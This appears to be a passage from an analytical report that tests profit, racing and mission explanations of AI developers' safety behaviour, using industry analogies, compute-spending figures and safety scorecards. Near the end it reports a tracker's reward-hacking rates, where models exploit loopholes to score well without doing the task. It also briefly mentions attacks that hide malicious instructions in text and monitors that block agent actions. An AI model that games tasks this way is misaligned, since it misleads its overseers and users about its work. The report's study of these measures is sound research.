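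A later study by Madsen of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 found a different pattern. Madsen told BYU News that airlines are generally safest when their financial results are either much better or much worse than in the recent past. Every 10% by which an airline missed or beat its profit goal was associated with a 7% lower likelihood of an accident. Madsen did not think managers were consciously cutting safety to reach a financial target.

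The two studies can both be right, because Rose compared profit margins while Madsen compared each airline with its own recent results. But a simple profit model doesn't explain why accidents would be most likely close to a target, since a dollar that just meets the target is worth no more to the owners than any other. Simon's satisficing managers, who care whether results are good enough, fit the pattern better. Bonuses that depend on reaching a target could also produce this pattern. If AI developers behave the same way, the most dangerous quarter may be one when a developer is just short of its forecast, rather than one when it loses billions.

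### Nuclear reactors under new owners

American nuclear power plants provide a more direct test of how stronger profit incentives affect safety. After states restructured their electricity markets, price-regulated utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent companies that sold power on the open market. Hausman's working paper *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2011) reports that some policymakers feared profit-maximizing companies would ignore safety, while others expected them to work hard to avoid costly shutdowns.

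The published version of *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared the change in safety at the reactors that utilities sold with the change at those they kept. Suppose yearly safety problems fell from ten to six at the sold reactors and from ten to eight at the others. The comparison would attribute two of the four avoided problems to the sale, because the other two would probably have been avoided anyway. Hausman found that safety improved after the sales, even though the reactors generated more electricity. Her article for a general audience, *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse* (Hausman, 2014), was more cautious, concluding that safety had not deteriorated and might have improved.

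The owner of a 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells electricity at $50 per megawatt-hour loses $1.2 million in revenue each day the plant is shut. A utility with regulated prices stood to lose less from a shutdown if it could recover its costs from customers. A forecaster who assumes that owners want profit can therefore predict the improvement, but only if the forecaster also knows what a shutdown costs. The pessimists had also assumed that the new owners wanted profit, but they predicted the opposite.

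The sales changed several things at once, including who owned the plants, how they earned money and often who managed them, so the result may partly reflect better management. Federal inspectors also continued to supervise every plant. Most importantly, the data cover only failures short of a catastrophe, since no reactor in the comparison had a meltdown. A severe accident could cost far more than the owner would ever pay, because American law limits a nuclear operator's liability.

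### Lenient emissions tests

Competition made safety worse in a business where customers wanted less of it. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Victor Bennett and colleagues examined 28 million vehicle emissions tests from more than 11,000 garages in New York State. Drivers choose which garage tests their car, and almost all want it to pass, but the pollution from a car that should have failed harms everyone else.

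Garages with more competitors nearby passed vehicles at considerably higher rates. They were also more likely to lose a customer after failing a car, which explains why leniency was profitable. New garages appeared to use leniency to attract business. Garages choose their locations, so some of the difference could come from the neighbourhoods, but this is less likely to be the whole explanation because customers left after their cars failed.

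The garages' leniency could have been predicted from the profit motive alone. Regulation restricted the price of a test, so garages couldn't compete by lowering it, which is the situation Dewatripont and Tirole warned about. Reactor owners presumably wanted money too, but a shutdown hurts the owner, whereas a garage pleases its customers by passing vehicles that should fail.

Some safety measures put AI developers in the same position as the garages. A user whose request a free chatbot refuses can immediately try another, and the stricter developer can't cut its price to keep that user. Outside evaluators are also tempted to be lenient if developers can choose who tests their models. An evaluator known for failing models could lose customers to a more lenient one, and adding evaluators would make that worse unless someone other than the developers assigned them.

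### Racing for scientific credit

Structural biologists determine the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which also records objective measures of each structure's quality. Scientists who publish a structure first get more credit. In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein used information available before each project was finished to estimate how much attention its structure would attract. The most promising projects drew the most competition, and scientists finished them faster and produced worse structures.

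Promising proteins might simply be harder to work on, so Hill and Stein looked at scientists whose jobs depended less on publishing first. These scientists rushed promising projects less, and the quality of those projects fell less. If difficulty were the whole explanation, the pattern should have been about as strong in both groups. The groups may have differed in other ways, such as funding or equipment, but this comparison comes closer than any other study here to changing the motive while keeping the task the same.

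A model that assumed only commercial profit would not have predicted this race, because the scientists were competing for credit. Money probably mattered somewhat, since publishing first can lead to a better job. Still, people can sacrifice quality for speed even when they have nothing to sell. If researchers at AI developers value being first in the same way, removing the commercial prize would weaken the race less than Gan's model implies.

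In *Scooped!*, Hill and Stein also estimated that the team that lost such a race received about 45% of the two papers' combined citations. Scientists they surveyed expected a larger penalty for losing. The same mistake could matter a great deal in AI. In the worked example from Tan's model, developers race when the prize exceeds 12.5 if second place brings nothing, but only when it exceeds 125 if second place brings 45%. Developers who wrongly believed that the winner takes everything would race for prizes between those values.

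### What carries over to AI

The conditions that shaped these results apply to AI developers only in part.

| Condition | Where it mattered | AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can count failures | Airlines report accidents | Customers notice outages, but a developer can often keep failures in internal tests private |
| A regulator can stop operations | Airlines and reactors need official approval to operate | Most safety commitments are voluntary |
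| A failure quickly reduces income | A reactor that shuts down earns nothing | True of outages and abusive answers, but rarely of harm to strangers |
| Customers can leave | Drivers left garages that failed their cars | True, but customers may leave because a model is too strict as well as because it is unsafe |
| Outsiders can measure quality | The Protein Data Bank records it for each structure | Public tests exist, but developers can tune models to them |
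| Being first brings credit | Structural biologists rushed their most promising projects | Probably true of many researchers and founders |

Profit models should therefore work best for failures that customers notice and dislike, such as outages, data leaks and abusive answers. They should also predict too little safety where customers prefer leniency, as the garages' customers did. None of these industries' records shows how companies behave when their product could cause a catastrophe for everyone, the situation most of the race models describe.

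Researchers would also struggle to repeat Rose's airline study with AI developers. She had up to 30 years of records for each of 35 airlines, and accidents were still rare enough to limit what she could test. Following five frontier developers for three years would provide only 15 yearly observations. Reports of near-misses would help, because near-misses are much more common than disasters. But developers, like airlines, would have to decide which events counted as incidents, so the most careful developer could easily end up with the worst record because it counted more events.

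## What developers spend on safety and capability

Most predictions from single-motive models are about spending. Spending should be easier to count than incidents, because a company has invoices for its chips and a payroll for its staff, but developers publish very little about it. The most detailed public figure covers one week at one company and depends heavily on what that company counted as safety.

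### What counts as safety spending

AI developers have no common definition of safety spending. Anthropic counts work such as alignment, interpretability and evaluations, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). Alignment research is meant to make models do what people intend, interpretability research examines what happens inside them, and evaluations test them for dangerous abilities or behaviour. Another developer might include lawyers, computer security or the software that blocks requests for bomb recipes.

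Training methods that serve both safety and capability are especially hard to classify. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give more of the kind they prefer. Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence*, an interview with an Anthropic researcher in an investor's newsletter, describes how this method began as a safety project and turned out to be what made chatbots good. The researcher compared safety work to seat belts and airbags, which make a car usable. To test a company's motives, an observer would need to know how much of its safety spending it expects to earn back, but no company's accounts show this.

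The share of research spending that counts as safety can vary several-fold with the definition. Suppose 6% of a developer's research computing power serves only safety, 20% serves safety and capability equally, and the rest serves only capability. The safety share is then 6% or 26%, depending on whether the developer counts the middle group as safety. Anthropic counted it as capability work and therefore called its figures conservative, Soni reported for Reuters in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Someone still has to judge whether a project serves both aims equally.

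Safety research also needs more than compute. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) notes Anthropic's caveat that some safety research relies more on human expertise. A hypothetical developer might spend $5 billion on research compute and $1 billion on research staff. If safety gets 6% of the compute and 20% of the staff, it gets $500 million of the $6 billion, or 8.3%. The developer could advertise the 20% and a critic could quote the 6%, since both figures are accurate.

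Some safety spending goes to monitoring rather than research. Anthropic runs software that checks every action of its internal AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves. In August 2026, the software examined more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in total. A second system flagged about 100,000 records a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those went to humans, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. This checking uses compute, but a developer could reasonably count it as research, security or ordinary operations.

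### One week at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gave the public a first look at how the company divides its compute. About 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development (R&D) from July 13 to 20 went to safety work.

Press accounts disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures. Soni, Mint, Business Today and Infobae all describe it as safety's share of the compute used for AI-driven R&D, meaning research that AI agents carry out. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) instead describes it as AI-driven R&D's share of all R&D compute. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, gives a range of 6 to 12% for "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research, which makes sense only if both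 numbers are safety shares. Only EconoTimes gives the other version, and it published more than a month after the others, so the 12% is very probably a safety share.

If so, AI-driven research used at most about half of Anthropic's R&D compute that week. Otherwise the safety work done by agents would have exceeded the company's total safety work.

Safety can have a larger share of the compute that agents use than of all R&D compute, even if nobody has used automation to favour safety. Suppose R&D uses 100 units of compute. One big training run directed by humans uses 50, and agents use the other 50, including all 6 units used for safety. Safety then gets 6% of the total and 12% of what the agents use. The 12% share alone doesn't show that automation helps safety more than capability. Whether it does is one of the questions that Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*,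 want better data to answer.

Because some training runs are so big, safety's share of R&D compute in a single week can also differ greatly from its share over a year. If a run that uses 40 of those 100 units stops and the chips go to serving customers, safety's share rises from 6% to 10% without any extra safety work. Such interruptions happen. The Indian Express (2026) found in Anthropic's prospectus that the company had delayed the initial training of an advanced model by more than a month to protect its technology from theft, and had separately suspended some higher-risk training exercises.

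### From a share to dollars

Publicly traded American companies have to report what they spend on research, but no rule requires them to disclose how much of it is for safety. The Indian Express gives Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost for the first half of 2026 as a single total of $8.95 billion, or 55% of revenue. A year earlier the cost was $2.33 billion, about twice its revenue then.

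Six per cent of $8.95 billion is about $0.54 billion. This is a loose upper limit on what Anthropic spent on compute for safety research in those six months, because the 6% applies only to R&D, while the $8.95 billion also paid for answering customers' questions. The actual figure depends on how much of the compute spending went to R&D. Epoch AI's *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (2025) estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, about $5 billion of it on research and training and $2 billion on serving users. Anthropic's R&D share in 2026 may well have been lower than OpenAI's in 2024, since Anthropic's sales had grown about fourteenfold in a year.

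The table shows the safety compute, in billions of dollars, that different assumptions imply for the half-year.

| R&D's share of compute cost | Safety gets 3% of R&D compute | Safety gets 6% | Safety gets 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| 50% | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 70% | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| 100% | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1.07 |

The ceiling holds only if the July week, which fell after the half-year ended, was typical. If safety usually got 12% of R&D compute and R&D used 70% of the total, Anthropic would have spent $0.75 billion on safety compute. The ceiling also excludes salaries, security, monitoring, and work that serves safety and capability equally.

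Half a billion dollars is about 3% of Anthropic's first-half revenue of $16.3 billion. The company had an operating loss of $693 million in those six months, so it would still have lost money if it had spent nothing on compute for safety research. An outsider also could not detect a change in safety spending from the company's profits, because the operating result swings by several times more than any plausible safety budget. It improved by about $2.6 billion between the first quarter and the second, then worsened by about $1.5 billion in the third.

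Anyone who models Anthropic as a profit-maximiser also has to choose a measure of profit. The company's net loss for the half-year was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge caused by a rise in the value of instruments that convert into shares. Zvi, who considers the company profitable, points to its positive cash flow of $3.9 billion over the same period.

Zvi also calculates that Anthropic still has most of the $141 billion it has raised. A shortage of money therefore can't explain why safety gets 6% of R&D compute rather than 10%, but a shortage of chips might. If half of Anthropic's compute served customers in the first half of 2026, each dollar spent on that half brought in about $3.64. Moving $0.27 billion of safety compute to customers could then have raised revenue by about $1 billion, if there was enough unmet demand.

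Safety research costs a company much less when it runs on chips that customers don't need. Anthropic has promised to pay Google at least $114.5 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, mostly whether or not it uses the capacity. About 80% of its first-half revenue came from customers who pay by use and can cut back. If they did, Anthropic would have idle chips that it had to pay for anyway. Even a company that wanted only profit might lend those chips to its safety researchers, so a fall in demand could raise safety's share of compute.

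Enforcing its rules may cost Anthropic more than safety research does. The company estimates that 5 to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. Anthropic earns money from these customers while it investigates them, so catching them sooner would reduce its sales. It would also free the compute they use, and not every violation is dangerous.

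### OpenAI's 20%

OpenAI made the best-known promise about safety spending in July 2023. In *Introducing Superalignment*, it announced a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and said it would dedicate 20% of the compute it had secured by then to this work over four years.

OpenAI's promised 20% isn't directly comparable to Anthropic's 6%, because the two percentages have different denominators. OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by mid-2023, and its compute then grew very fast. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 100,000 H100 chips at the end of 2023, 400,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. If OpenAI meant roughly the 2023 figure, the team was due about 20,000 chips, which would have been 5% of OpenAI's compute by the end of 2024 and 1.2% a year later. If "secured" included capacity that OpenAI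 had ordered but not yet received, the team was due more.

The team probably never got that much. In May 2024, Jeremy Kahn reported in *Fortune* that, according to about half a dozen people familiar with the team, OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and never came close to giving it 20%. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned that month and wrote that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then dissolved the team, less than a year after announcing it, and moved its remaining members to other groups.

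Kahn's sources may have had grievances, and OpenAI did other safety work that the pledge didn't cover. Still, the episode is better evidence of OpenAI's priorities than a budget share would be, because the managers who turned down the requests had to choose which work got the chips. A company that wanted profit or first place would have made the same choice, but so would a company with a safety mission if its leaders believed that staying at the frontier served the mission better than this team's research. Leike evidently disagreed, and moved to Anthropic. Besley and Ghatak's model predicts such departures when an employer and its staff no longer share a mission.

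### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI don't appear to have published a comparable safety share. Outsiders also don't know how much compute Google's and Meta's frontier laboratories use. Google has stated that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which serves companies that rent chips and paying customers of Google's own AI models. Google DeepMind shares the rest with uses such as recommending videos. Third-party estimates for Meta in mid-2025 put about half of its compute in frontier AI and half in choosing posts and advertisements, but Epoch AI thinks the balance has since shifted towards frontier AI. xAI's compute is easier to measure because most of its chips were in its two Memphis data centres at the end of 2025, but the total doesn't show how much goes to safety.

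Staff numbers are sometimes public, but usually without enough context to show a developer's priorities. In *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (2024), Rohin Shah and two colleagues wrote that their team had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in 2024 up to the time of writing, so it had almost doubled. If the company's capability teams grew as fast, its priorities hadn't changed. Outsiders who compare developers therefore rely mostly on published research and on scorecards of safety practices.

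### How much society should spend

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, estimated how much society as a whole should spend. In his model, people face a one-time risk of extinction from AI and can give up some of their income to reduce it. The best share of income to spend, s, satisfies

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × V

where η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, δ is the risk, and V is the value of the rest of a person's life, measured in years of consumption. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, or roughly 180 times a year's consumption. With a risk of 1% and an η of 0.01, society should spend about 1.8% of its income.

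Jones then worked through a fuller version in which half of the 1% risk is avoidable and spending an entire year's national income would remove half of that avoidable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of national income every year for a decade, or 8.3% if the risk is 0.5%. Across many random combinations of assumptions, the best spending averages above 8%, and spending at least 1% is worthwhile in most cases. Jones puts no value on future generations, and including them would raise the figures. Spending is not worthwhile if the risk is low and money does little to reduce it.

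The percentages seem too high for the risks that Jones attaches to them. He estimates that removing all of the avoidable risk in the main case is worth about 0.6 of a year's income to each person, but spending 15.8% of income a year for ten years costs about 1.6 years' income. The model appears to compare the benefit of ten years of spending with the cost of one. If the cost of all ten years is included, the same formula gives 15.8% for a risk of 10%, 8.3% for a risk of 5%, and nothing for a risk of 1%. Many experts would accept the higher risk estimates. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, though they weren't estimating the risk for a single decade.

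If the higher risk estimates are right, developers' safety budgets are tiny relative to the risk. Epoch AI puts the world's spending on AI chips and data centres at close to $1 trillion a year, or about 3% of American GDP, so 1% is about $330 billion. Anthropic's ceiling of $0.54 billion for half a year is about $1.1 billion a year, roughly a three-hundredth of that. Anthropic couldn't reach $330 billion by caring more, since its entire compute bill was running at about $18 billion a year. Governments and others would have to pay most of that sum.

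Jones's numbers also show how large the externality could be. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. A company's 5,000 employees, considering only their own lives, would together pay $500 million to avoid that risk. The United States, with about 340 million people, would pay $34 trillion. A developer could therefore spend heavily to protect its own staff and still spend far less than the risk to everyone else justifies.

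### Testing motives with spending data

Anthropic's 6% rules out very little beyond the claims that the company spends nothing on safety research or gives it most of the R&D compute. The figure is consistent with all four candidate motives, because nobody knows what share would maximise Anthropic's profits. If that share is 2%, the company is giving up money for safety, and if it is 10%, the company is neglecting safety work that would pay for itself.

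Changes in safety's share of compute would be more informative, particularly when something outside the company causes them. The opening date of a new data centre, for example, depends on construction and has little to do with how worried a developer is about safety. Suppose new chips double a developer's R&D compute from 100 units to 200, and safety's share falls from 6% to 4%. Safety compute has risen from 6 units to 8, so safety received only 2% of the new compute. A developer that had been short of chips and wanted to do more safety work would have given safety more than that, unless its safety researchers had no use for more compute. The computing power that Anthropic is renting from xAI would allow such a test if Anthropic published safety's share from before and after the new compute arrived.

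Figures reported regularly would also show whether a developer moves compute from safety to capability when a rival pulls ahead. Anthropic expects its own numbers to shift if the industry coordinates to slow down, which implies that rivalry affects them now. A shift after such an agreement would support the view that rivalry affects the numbers, but it wouldn't show why Anthropic had been racing.

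Even with weekly figures, which would give 52 observations a year for one company, such a test would need several years of data because the lead seldom passes from one company to another. Data from five developers would help only if they all counted safety work in the same way. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track how researchers divide their time as well as how much of their R&D budget goes to compute. Tracking time would capture safety work that needs people more than chips.

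Publishing the share regularly also gives developers a reason to inflate it. A manager could quickly raise it by reclassifying projects that serve both aims. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor these measurements, which would make reclassification harder to hide. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) goes further and proposes that companies log every computing job, including its chip-hours, user, model and data. The companies would then sort the jobs into capability work and everything else, and publish the totals. In the paper's hypothetical example, a slowdown cuts capability research from 66% of a company's compute to 20%.

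Dean and Larsen warn that companies with a strong reason to cheat could defeat the basic version of their scheme, but argue that stricter audits could keep the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of a company's compute, auditors could easily confirm a fall in capability research from 66% to 20% of compute, but could miss a doubling of a safety share as small as Anthropic's. Capability spending would then be much easier to verify than safety spending, even though a safety mission gives no clear basis for predicting how much a company will spend on capability.

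## Comparisons of safety practice across developers

Developers keep most of their safety budgets secret, so outsiders compare what they publish, what they promise and how their AI systems behave. These comparisons can test single-motive models. Two companies that want the same thing and face the same market should end up with similar safety practices. Polborn's race model is an extreme version of this prediction, in which every developer ends up as reckless as the one that most values winning. If large differences last for years, the companies probably have different motives, customers or market positions.

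### Grades for nine companies

The broadest scorecard is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, from company documents, news reports, test results and a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas covering 37 indicators, and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area and then averaged the six areas, on a scale from 0 for an F to 4.0 for an A.

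Anthropic came first with 2.66, ahead of OpenAI (2.28), Google DeepMind (2.01) and Meta (1.32). Two Chinese companies, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, scored 0.88 and 0.87. The other three failed: xAI (0.65), China's DeepSeek (0.47) and France's Mistral (0.33). The table gives the frontier developers' grades by area.

| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
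| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |

Anthropic's lead over OpenAI comes mostly from the last two rows, governance and information sharing. Converted to numbers, OpenAI's grades total 2.7 points less than Anthropic's across the six areas, and 1.6 of those points are in these two rows. The companies have the same grade in risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous capabilities, and in existential safety, which covers research and plans for controlling very powerful AI. The overall scores show that Anthropic is more open and has better formal safeguards, but they are weak evidence that it does more safety work.

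The gap between the leaders and xAI is much harder to dismiss, because xAI trails in every area. A lack of money is unlikely to explain the gap, since xAI is probably among the five developers with the most computing power. Being a newcomer might explain some of it. All three failing companies began in 2023, and Jagadeesan and colleagues predicted that newcomers would spend less on safety because they face less scrutiny. Newcomers have also had less time to build safety teams.

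Anthropic has ranked first since the first edition in 2024, when it got a C and the other five companies got a D+ or lower, according to *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post. Below it, Meta rose from sixth to fourth between December 2025 and July 2026, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Some of xAI's fall may come from changes in the evidence, because the institute added indicators for safety incidents and military use, and xAI did not return the survey this time. OpenAI's drop from a C+ to a C means even less, because its score was only 0.02 short of a C+.

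A lasting gap of this size counts against the simple version of Polborn's model. But the companies look more alike on measures that could delay a release. The Future of Life Institute found that no company had run controlled trials of how much its flagship model helps people cause harm, and that almost none had obtained a genuinely independent review of its safety tests. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened earlier promises to pause. Shared competitive pressure would explain these similarities better than it explains the differences in openness.

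### What companies disclose

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have measured openness separately since 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) gave 13 companies scores out of 100 for what they disclose about their flagship models, including training data, computing power, risks and use. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. The researchers changed many of the indicators for 2025, so the size of the fall is uncertain. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14.

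Companies' positions in this index have been much less stable than Anthropic's first place on safety. Of the six companies that appeared in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI were the most transparent in 2023 and the least transparent in 2025. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 in the last year. A fixed motive can explain this reversal only if circumstances also changed, for example if keeping a model secret became more valuable.

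Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* attributes the pattern mainly to how much each company chooses to prioritise transparency, rather than to industry-wide incentives. This seems to understate the role of incentives. The top three companies (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) all sell mainly to businesses, which often need documentation before they can approve a purchase. Wan and colleagues found Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in the middle of the ranking, and suggested that large developers want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a very high one, which is an industry-wide incentive.

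The type of product also affects how thoroughly developers document their models. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, compares the documentation of 39 models against 21 questions drawn from European AI law. Open-weight models from Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft all scored 31 out of 42. People who run a model on their own computers need to know more about it than people who use a chatbot, so four quite different companies had a similar reason to document their models.

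### Promises to governments

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on matters such as testing, security and public reporting. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored each company on evidence it had published by the end of 2024. OpenAI satisfied 25, Anthropic 24 and Google 23. The average was 16. Apple, which signed last, satisfied four.

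The order of the top three means little, because the two researchers who independently scored every company disagreed on 117 of the 480 judgements, or about seven per company, before the whole team settled on final scores. The larger divide is between the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety, which averaged 74%, and the other ten companies, which averaged 41%. The ten include Adobe and Palantir, whose businesses differ greatly from a frontier developer's, so their low scores don't show that they care less about safety.

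Differences between the commitments are more useful for judging motives. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which helps to sell them. The average score for protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model, was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A profit-seeking company would probably publish what attracts customers and neglect the rest, but it would also have a good reason to protect its weights. Because good security sometimes requires secrecy, some of the companies that scored zero may have excellent security that they don't disclose.

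The commitments that 20 companies made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 are easier to check, because they include publishing a safety framework. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the 20 had not published one, including three Chinese signatories, Zhipu (now Z.ai), MiniMax and 01.AI. Publishing a document costs very little compared with training a model, so expense does little to explain the omission. These companies may have expected that no customer or regulator at home would ask for a framework.

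The 12 frameworks that companies did publish vary in quality. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice from the 12 frameworks on each criterion would score 54%. At least one company has already committed to each of those practices, so most companies could promise far more than they do.

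Several of the frameworks measure risk relative to what competitors' models already make possible. If one developer releases something dangerous, the others can then treat a similar release as adding little risk. This reasoning fits the race models, though a developer with a safety mission might reason the same way.

A framework is also only a promise, and *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that outsiders often can't tell whether a company is keeping it. Even changes to the text can be hard to follow. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, found that Anthropic had published a marked-up comparison for every revision of its main policy since version 2.2, while xAI had published no account of any of its four revisions.

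### Counting safety research

Published research is more direct evidence of a developer's safety work than its promises are. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams, 2024) identified 80 papers on technical safety from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. AI Lab Watch kept a list of developers' safety research until September 2025, and the Future of Life Institute added later papers and more companies to it for its 2026 index. The index's panel judges each company's research record as a whole rather than by the number of papers. It put Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind ahead in existential safety only because of their research and their support for outside researchers, and found no explicit safety strategy at any of the three.

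Raw counts of safety papers favour large companies. If one company has 500 researchers and publishes 20 safety papers, while another has 2,000 and publishes 40, the smaller company publishes twice as many per researcher. Counts also leave out findings that a company keeps secret because they would help attackers or competitors. And a company that cares only about money may still publish safety papers, because they attract recruits.

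Developers can also be compared by the test results they publish with a new model. *Silent Updates* (2026) found that seven of nine providers published numerical safety results and six compared them with the previous version's. Publishing some safety results is therefore common among the best-known providers and does little to distinguish a company. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards, the documents that describe a model at its release. More than 90% contained the usual technical categories, but many safety-critical categories appeared in fewer than half.

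### Does a close rival change safety practice?

No one appears to have published a statistical study of whether developers test less, or disclose less, when a rival is close, when releases come faster, or when they fall behind in the rankings.

The nearest evidence comes from a laboratory experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), in which participants who were behind in a race chose the unsafe option more often. The researchers found this pattern in an exploratory analysis and had not preregistered it as a prediction. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how people would behave without one. The risk also fell only on the person who took it, whereas much of the harm from an unsafe AI model would fall on others.

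*Racing to Release* (2026) uses data on AI models that people adapted from open-source ones and shared online. It links the number of likes a model received to when it was released and how many others were released around the same time. Likes measure popularity, and the study leaves safety evaluations to future work.

A direct study would follow the same developers over several years and check whether their testing time, and how much they let outside testers examine, changed with how far they were behind the leader. Simply comparing leaders with laggards would be misleading, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind differ from xAI and Mistral in much more than rank.

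### Few companies and indirect evidence

The small number of developers makes false patterns easy to find. Suppose a researcher ranks the five frontier developers by safety score, and then by something that might explain it, such as income from other businesses. Of the 120 possible orders, five match the safety ranking perfectly or with one pair of neighbours swapped, so a match that close would occur by luck about 4% of the time. If the researcher tried seven unrelated explanations, at least one would match that closely by luck about 26% of the time.

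Much of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges it can't verify their claims and often can't distinguish poor practice from poor disclosure. Only five of the nine companies answered its latest survey. Wan and colleagues found that companies scored considerably higher when they prepared their own transparency reports, so a company with a large communications team could improve its score without making its models safer.

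Scores also depend on the scorers' own views. The institute gives developers credit for endorsing an October 2025 statement that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe. A developer could spend heavily on safety and still refuse to sign, particularly if it thinks the world is better off with careful companies leading the field.

Tests of models' behaviour avoid some of these problems. In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched a tracker whose measures include reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives reward hacking rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for two Anthropic models, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. But Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best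 against attacks that hide malicious instructions in a text, with attackers succeeding 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts.

These results match the institute's low grade for xAI but not the top of its ranking, where Anthropic is ahead of OpenAI. They also suggest that a single score per company can be misleading, since Google had one of the worst results on one test and, with a different model, the best on another. Behaviour is an imperfect measure of effort, because a developer might spend a lot on safety and fail, or get a well-behaved model as a by-product of making it more useful.

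### Anthropic and Google DeepMind compared

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both sell general-purpose models near the top of the capability rankings, but they have different owners. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in November 2026 on an independent index that both companies cite. When the Future of Life Institute collected its evidence, Anthropic still depended on private investors, while Google DeepMind's publicly traded parent, Alphabet, could pay for research from its advertising income.

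Their safety practices look similar on some measures. They got the same grade for risk assessment, and they differed on only one indicator for the White House commitments. Anthropic did better in the institute's other five areas, most clearly in governance (a B against a C-). But comparing companies with different owners on governance is partly circular, because the institute's governance indicators include a company's legal structure. Excluding governance reduces Anthropic's average lead, calculated from the letter grades, from 0.60 to 0.46.

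If the remaining gap is real, spare money is not enough to produce better safety practice, since Alphabet has far more of it than Anthropic, which was losing money for most of the period. Anthropic follows the better practices while selling competitive models, so Google cannot claim that they are impossible for a frontier developer. The gap would also be evidence against any model that gives both companies the same motive and the same circumstances.

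Profit alone could explain both companies' behavior if their circumstances differ. Anthropic has built its reputation on safety, so openness may earn it more customers and recruits than it would earn Google. Google can rely on its existing products to bring in users, and a company of its size may worry more about plaintiffs' lawyers reading what it publishes. The mission explanation also remains possible, because Anthropic's leaders may care more about safety.

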